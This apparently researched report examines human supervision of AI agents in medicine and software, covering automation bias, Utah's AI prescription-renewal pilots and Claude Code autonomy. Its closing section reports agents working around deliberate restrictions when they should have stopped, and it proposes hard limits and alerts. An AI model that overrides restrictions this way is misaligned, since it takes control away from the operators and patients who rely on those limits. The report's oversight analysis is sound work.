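Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The review reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, and clinicians would come to trust a good system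 in practice the same way.

Showing the sources behind an AI's answer can make physicians more likely to accept its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer multiple-choice questions, see the answer and sources from an AI called CORA, and then answer again. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 cases if a source did.

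The physicians had reason to trust the sources, because CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when a source supported its answer and 65.8 percent when none did. The sample was small, and the sources were not randomly assigned. Still, a supervisor who checks an agent's references may feel more certain without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

### When the supervisor is the weaker judge

The counts that Chanda and colleagues published also allow a comparison with simply copying the AI.

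| Final answer | Correct, out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physicians' own answers | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physicians' answers after seeing CORA's | 608 (82.6%) |
| CORA's answer every time | 644 (87.5%) |
| Correct whenever either the physician or CORA was | 692 (94.0%) |

The AI helped the physicians a good deal, but they would have done better still by copying all its answers. Compared with copying, using their own judgement gained them 31 correct answers and lost them 67. The last row shows that the physicians still had something to contribute. They knew the right answer in 48 cases where CORA was wrong, and a perfect way of settling disagreements would have used that knowledge.

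The physicians had trouble knowing when to trust themselves. In the 219 cases where only one of the two, the physician or CORA, was right, CORA was right in 171, or 78 percent. A physician who knows only that the AI disagrees should therefore usually accept its answer. Overruling it requires some further reason, such as a fact the AI lacked. The physicians did show some discernment, because they kept their own answer more often when it was right. But when they rejected CORA's answer in these 219 cases, they were right only 31 times out of 92.

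Other trials had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model did well on its own. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI helped physicians whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone. Forming an opinion first therefore does not fully prevent automation bias. The physicians in Chanda's study also formed their opinions first, and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

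The supervisor's skill also matters. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. A hospital can't assume that any clinician who is free to supervise an agent is skilled enough to correct it.

These findings give some support to Emanuel's prediction that human review may make results worse as models improve. But the evidence comes mostly from written cases and exam questions, in which someone has already selected the relevant facts. With real patients in Boston, the clinicians' plans were better than the AI's in some respects. Supervisors may be worse than the AI at diagnosis but better at judging practical matters, such as whether a patient can get to a scan.

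### Approving, correcting and answering for a decision

In the g-AMIE study, the supervising physician had three jobs with different requirements: approving the AI's work, correcting it, and acting as if responsible for the patient's outcome.

A physician who is worse than the AI at diagnosis can still usefully judge whether its decisions may go ahead, for example by noticing that nobody asked about the patient's other drugs, or that the plan relies on a test the clinic doesn't offer. To do this, the physician needs time and the power to refuse. The GP who signed Emily Chesterton's prescription could have refused, but didn't have enough time to judge whether to sign it.

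Correcting an AI's decision helps only if the supervisor is more likely than the AI to be right in that case. When the AI is usually the better judge, a hospital could let supervisors block a diagnosis but not rewrite it alone. A second physician would compare the AI's version with the supervisor's without knowing which was which. Edits changed the quality of the AI's diagnosis in 17 of Google's 60 cases, and made it worse in 13 of them. If a second physician had picked the better version 80 percent of the time, only about 3 of the 17 patients, rather than 13, would have ended up with the worse one. The drawback is that every disputed diagnosis would need a second review.

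That rule should require a second opinion only when the supervisor wants to make care less urgent than the AI recommends. If a physician thinks that a breathless patient should go to hospital tonight and the AI recommends an appointment tomorrow, waiting for a second opinion could be dangerous, so the physician should be free to send the patient on their own authority.

A supervisor who answers for a decision must explain it to the patient, correct what went wrong and accept the legal consequences. They can do this without being a better judge than the agent, but the responsibility affects their decisions. A physician who expects blame for accepting an AI's wrong diagnosis, but none for overruling a right one, will overrule too often. It would be fairer for the hospital to answer for the diagnoses, since it chose the agent and can measure the agent's record. The physician would answer for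 their review, which means reading the case, acting on obvious problems and making sure that someone followed up.

A hospital can easily find out which decisions its supervisors improve, because it already has the agent's draft and the physician's edited version of each case. Every month it could give a random sample of both to reviewers who don't know which is which, along with each patient's later outcome. If edits improve follow-up plans but make diagnoses worse, as they tended to in Google's study, the hospital can ask supervisors to spend their time on the plans.

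## AI agents in use and when they stop to ask

In Utah, the state government decides who checks the AI and for how long, whereas researchers decided this in the experiments described so far. Under a waiver of state law, an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. A physician approves each renewal for now, but the plan is for the system to issue most of them alone.

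### Prescription renewals in Utah

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence as long as the company keeps to the terms. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician wrote the original, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

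The agreement lists about 190 permitted drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) names four exclusions: controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion is applied loosely, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin even though the memorandum notes that a patient's kidney function bears on whether to renew it.

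To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with Surescripts, an electronic record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It hands the case to a physician if

- Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule;
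- the case falls outside clinical guidelines, seems complex or contains conflicting information;
- the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing complications; or
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

The Surescripts trigger uses data from outside the conversation, but the triggers for complexity and complications depend much more on the AI's own assessment. Patients and pharmacists may catch some of the cases the AI gets wrong. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI, which gives them a reason to check it more carefully.

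In May 2026 the Office proposed firmer rules for some of the riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding, the system would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers that interact with the drug, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The Office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

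The memorandum also covered responsibility for mistakes. Doctronic's public terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The agreement still shields clinicians from discipline if their only part in a renewal was lending their name, so once the system works alone, a physician's name on the bottle will not mean that a physician looked at the case.

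### The first results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The system escalated the remaining 28 percent, and physicians considered 31 percent of those escalations overcautious. Applied to 1,000 requests, these rates give the following:

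| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | Escalation was overcautious | 87 |

These are decent results for a new system, and the errors were mostly in the safer direction. About three months after the launch, the Office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its system and its physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

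Agreement between a physician and an AI is also an incomplete measure of safety, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. TechTarget reports that physicians wanted more information, including laboratory results. Surescripts, a record of dispensed drugs, does not contain those results, so it would not show that a patient's kidneys had been failing since last year.

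The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This comparison is useful if two physicians independently reviewed the same random cases. The second opinions in the published figures can't be used to make it, because a second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would save physicians' time, but only if the system can distinguish the 87 needless escalations from the 193 appropriate ones. If it approved 100 of those 280 cases at random, about 69 would be cases that a physician thought it was right to escalate. The Office seems to understand this. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the Office called overcaution "appropriate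 and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

Nobody yet knows whether the pilot improves patients' health. The Office acknowledges on its status page that it has no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their drugs as prescribed, but faster renewals help only those who stop because renewing is a nuisance.

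### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members, including three PAs, signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because otherwise people may stay on the wrong drug or dose for years.

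The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the usual standard of care. It adds that practising medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

The reply is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't address what happens once physicians no longer see every case. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made that objection in May, warning that such designs move towards AI acting with less and less physician involvement. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards.

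The Office argues more convincingly that ordinary renewals involve much less reassessment than the board described. Clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. More than a fifth of Utah's adults have no primary care provider, so some patients would run out of their drug without an AI renewal. The Office fairly concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine them, while the AI can do neither. A full medical record is also most important in long-term illness.

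The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full record or arrange a video visit with a clinician. It instead recommended requiring the system only to offer both and to record why a patient declines. One reason was that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. That reason fits poorly with the Office's proposal, in the same memorandum, to require recent blood tests for several drugs still on the list.

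A state can waive only its own rules, as the law professor Sara Gerke points out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and such a system may also need federal approval as a medical device. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### More companies and different standards

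By October 2026 Utah had approved several more pilots. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne. August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans, but neither had started by early October. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the three newest pilots could eventually run without human review. The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Officials told the medical board that they had about 40 more proposals to evaluate.

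The three pilots with published phases all loosen supervision in the same order.

| Company | A physician reviews each case before issue | A physician reviews each case afterwards | A physician reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random cases each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Some cases each week |

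For Doctronic's second phase, the table follows the agreement, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10 percent of cases. Physicians would then review about 100 patients in that phase instead of 1,000.

To end its first phase, Doctronic must reach 250 patients and also show what the state calls "consistent safety". The agreement names measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but its description of the phases sets no minimum for them. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in the first phase.

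Legion has a clearer test. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with its AI more than 98 percent of the time in the first phase and more than 99 percent in the second. The system must also hand the case over immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

Passing a test with a clear threshold is weaker evidence than it seems when the sample is small. To exceed 98 percent agreement with physicians over 250 requests, Legion's AI can have at most four disagreements. A system that physicians would agree with only 97 percent of the time in the long run would still pass about one time in eight. The second phase allows only nine disagreements in 1,000, so it would almost certainly expose that system, but only after patients had received their drugs.

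Doctronic's 91 percent would fail Legion's test, and so would the "more than 96%" that Nolla cites for its own AI, if the true rate is close to that. The comparison is rough because the companies do different work and may count disagreements differently, but the state should be able to explain why one company has a numerical standard and another doesn't. But a strict standard also gives a company a reason to choose reviewers who rarely object, so the state would do better to choose the reviewers itself or plant cases that they ought to reject.

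Nolla's pilot goes further than prescription renewals because no clinician has diagnosed the patient. The AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments, all applied to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. These limits on what it can prescribe are sensible, but there is still a need to recognise when a patient's spots are something other than acne. As with NPs' apparently simple cases, the harm may fall mostly on patients who seemed to have a condition the AI could treat.

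### A new clinician's supervised period

Utah's three phases closely resemble the way hospitals supervise new clinicians, and correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4 on ten Cate's scale. The state's slides list a licence that includes a "digital residency" as one idea for permanent regulation.

In some ways Utah's version is stricter than the one for human clinicians. Missouri requires a physician to be present for an NP's first month but sets no standard for the NP's work in that month. Utah's physicians review every case, and the state collects monthly figures on how often they agree with the AI. Counting cases is also more sensible than counting weeks, because a month in which nobody uses the system gives no evidence of how well it works.

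But 250 patients is not many. An NP who sees 80 patients a week would see that many in about three weeks, and permission to work alone would cover only that NP's patients, while the AI's covers everyone in Utah who signs up. Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs, so the first phase averages 1.3 patients per drug. Most patients will presumably be taking the most common drugs, so physicians may not see the system handle some of the others before it renews them alone. The state could fix this by moving each group of drugs to the next phase separately. Blood pressure tablets might be ready after 250 patients, while blood thinners, with perhaps five, stay under prior review.

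A new clinician's supervisor can also walk into the room, ask the patient another question and see what the clinician missed. Doctronic's reviewers mostly work from what the AI has collected, much as the supervising physicians did in Google's g-AMIE study. Occasionally phoning randomly chosen patients and asking them the same questions again would show how often the AI's record is incomplete.

Clinicians also tend to improve during their supervised period, whereas an AI improves only if the developer changes it. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and continuous improvement, but its description of the phases has no rule for returning to full review after a major change. The state can modify or cancel the pilot at any time, so it could add such a rule.

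In the last phase, physicians would do roughly a third of the reviews they do now. At the published rates, 1,000 requests would produce 280 escalations and a sample of 36 to 72 renewals. A 10 percent sample would include about two of the 22 renewals that neither physician would have approved. Sampling can detect whether the system is getting worse, but protecting individual patients depends on the escalation triggers.

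### How people supervise a coding agent

Far more people supervise AI agents in software work than in medicine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action by default, but they could let the agent run without approval and step in when they wanted to. This choice resembles the one between direct and indirect supervision.

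Anthropic reported that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it for around ten sessions. These findings are consistent, because a user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, while a user who lets it run has to interrupt it.

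In hospitals, supervision loosens as the clinician gains experience, but here it loosened as the supervisor gained experience, which is a weaker reason for trust. Users may have learned what the agent does well or just got tired of clicking "approve". People who disliked the agent had probably also stopped using it, leaving a more trusting group. Anthropic notes that some of the change may reflect users adjusting the default setting to suit themselves. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how the actions that ran without approval turned out.

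The agent also paused on its own to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This is encouraging, particularly compared with the ward staff who didn't call the emergency team for most of the patients who needed it. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, which summarises the study, reports that the agent offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of its pauses and asked about a vague request in 13 percent.

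These pauses show that the agent recognises some occasions for asking, but they do not show what share it recognises. An agent that asked about trivial choices and never about dangerous ones could produce the same figures. Users' reasons for interrupting hint at what the agent misses. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply technical context that the agent lacked, and in at least some of those cases it presumably should have asked.

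Anthropic concludes that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. It bases this partly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person about five hours. A hospital wouldn't let a nurse practitioner work alone on procedures that succeed half the time, and a company shouldn't treat an estimate like this as a measure of how much freedom to give an agent.

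The study's great strength is its coverage of real work by a very large number of people, which no laboratory experiment can match. But it will date quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace the user's approval by default on most plans.

### Tests of whether agents ask

Researchers know what information is missing from a benchmark problem, so they can measure whether a model asks for it, which they can't do with usage data. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact and had them choose which question to ask. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning. They often failed to find the right question even when they could solve the complete problem. Skill at a task is therefore poor evidence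 that an agent will notice when it lacks something it needs.

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used tasks closer to real work. The researchers removed details from descriptions of software faults and let agents ask a simulated user for the missing information. The agents had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, but they did much better work when they asked. Better answers from the user would not have helped when an agent saw no need to ask.

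An agent should also decline what it cannot do. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no proper answer, such as those based on a false assumption. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24 percent worse at it on average. One likely reason is that such training mostly rewards reaching an answer.

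These models are all old now, and current ones may do much better. But the 2026 experiments on deferral also found models that asked for help at the wrong times. An operator should test the agent it plans to use by removing a necessary fact from some of the operator's past cases and counting how often the agent asks for it. The test should also include complete cases, because otherwise an agent that always asks would get a perfect score.

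### Agents that continue past a restriction

Sometimes an agent has enough information to know that it should stop, but carries on anyway. In most of the cases in Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the agent worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

This differs from the failure of Emily Chesterton's PA, who apparently did not notice that anything was seriously wrong. An agent that meets a restriction has already reached the point where it should stop. Better calibration won't help much if the agent is right that it can finish the task. Adding another trigger that relies on the agent to obey it won't help much either.

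The ward staff in Melbourne who recognised an unstable patient and did not call for help are a closer parallel. Their reasons were often social, and hospitals can address those. An agent's failure to ask probably has more to do with training. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and much of an agent's usefulness comes from getting past obstacles such as a missing file or a failed command. The same persistence does harm when someone put the obstacle there on purpose. A clinician who finds a drug cupboard locked understands that the lock is deliberate and could lose their licence for forcing it.

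Operators can make that distinction easier by having each restriction return a plain message that it is deliberate and that the agent should stop and contact a named person. They should not rely on the message alone. The firmest limits are those the agent cannot override, such as a payment system that rejects every large transfer the agent requests. Utah's hard stops against dispensing controlled substances are similar. A blocked action should also alert a person automatically, because the agent may then try another way.

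Reports like Anthropic's and inquiries into patients' deaths are good evidence that a failure can happen but poor evidence of how often it does. A developer that looks harder for failures will report more of them. To estimate the failure rate, an operator would need to place harmless restrictions in the agent's way during ordinary tasks, record every encounter, and publish how many times the agent stopped and how many times it did not.
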